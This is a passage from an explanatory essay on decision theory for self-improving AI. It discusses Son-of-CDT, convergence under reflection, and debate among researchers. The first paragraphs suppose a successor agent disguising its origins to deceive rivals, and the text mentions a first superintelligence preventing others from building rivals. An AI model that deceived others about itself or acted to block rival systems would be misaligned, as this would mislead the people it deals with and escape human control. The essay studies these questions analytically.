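Another participant noted that this requires the rival to know the successor's history. The successor could pretend not to descend from a causal agent, or at least leave the rival unsure. Suppose all other agents would refuse to settle for a cent but would agree to an even split. A rival that can't tell them from disguised successors gains by holding out for $9.99 only if successors make up more than about half of the agents it meets, so successors are fairly safe while they are rare. But a rival that had a copy of the causal agent's original code,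 or could reconstruct how the successor came to exist, might recognize the successor anyway.

Cohen's last argument was that the first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a rival. Success would protect it on Earth, but not from agents that already existed elsewhere, if dealing with them mattered. Yudkowsky accepted that people could plausibly use CDT for a first system with a narrow task, provided it considered only a limited range of things, wasn't superintelligent in every domain and couldn't freely rewrite itself.

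### Whether reflection leads to one procedure

The exchange with Cohen came up again in a later discussion of why early AI safety researchers thought they had to solve decision theory before anyone built a superintelligence. An AI system that could improve itself might notice that its decision procedure made it exploitable and replace that procedure, as it would fix any other fault. The researchers could then leave the problem to the system.

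Yudkowsky answers that self-improvement has several possible end points, and that a causal agent's is Son-of-CDT, not FDT. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris likewise thinks that decision theories resemble values more than beliefs about facts. Two intelligent agents that disagree about a fact can look at the evidence, but perhaps no evidence would get a causal and an evidential agent to agree on how to choose. He suggests building AI systems that avoid acting on decision theories people might reject after reflection, and that help people work out which ones they accept.

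Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considers this extremely unlikely. He expects greater intelligence to lead reliably to cooperation with copies of oneself. Shlegeris replied that a causal agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with its copies, but that the resulting procedure differs from the one an evidential agent would install.

Habryka accepted that agents won't all converge on one procedure. He compared decision theories to agents' starting probabilities. Two agents with different starting probabilities usually come to agree as they see more evidence, but an agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it. Starting points therefore fall into classes, and agents converge only within a class. He guessed that all the minds anyone builds would fall into a single class of decision theories, though he wasn't confident and said that nobody had studied it.

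The results for individual procedures fit convergence into several classes better than complete convergence or none. The successors of causal and evidential agents agree about predictions that depend on the switch, but not about earlier ones. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this difference, because each successor is the best by the standard the original agent used to choose it. Whether all real minds belong to one class is an empirical question. Some language models currently favour evidential answers, but this is weak evidence because further training moved one of them towards CDT.

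An AI system's starting decision procedure therefore matters most if the system will deal with agents that know, or can work out, what it was like before it rewrote itself. It matters much less if the system can switch before anyone examines it and will meet few agents that settled their policies before it switched. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves, and asks how far the attitudes of early AI systems and their developers might shape those of later systems even if nobody locks them in.

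Dai would prefer an AI system to work on decision theory as a philosophical problem before it devotes superhuman amounts of computation to following any particular theory, since it might then find flaws that its designers had missed in time to correct them. Yudkowsky argued in 2012 against relying on this, because people who don't know how to solve a philosophical problem can't be confident that a program they write will output the right answer. Dai agrees that there is a serious risk of the system doing philosophy badly. He worries less that it would settle on CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake. For example, it might simulate a rival for too long before deciding which deals to refuse, which would give the rival a reason to commit to accepting only a deal in its own favour.
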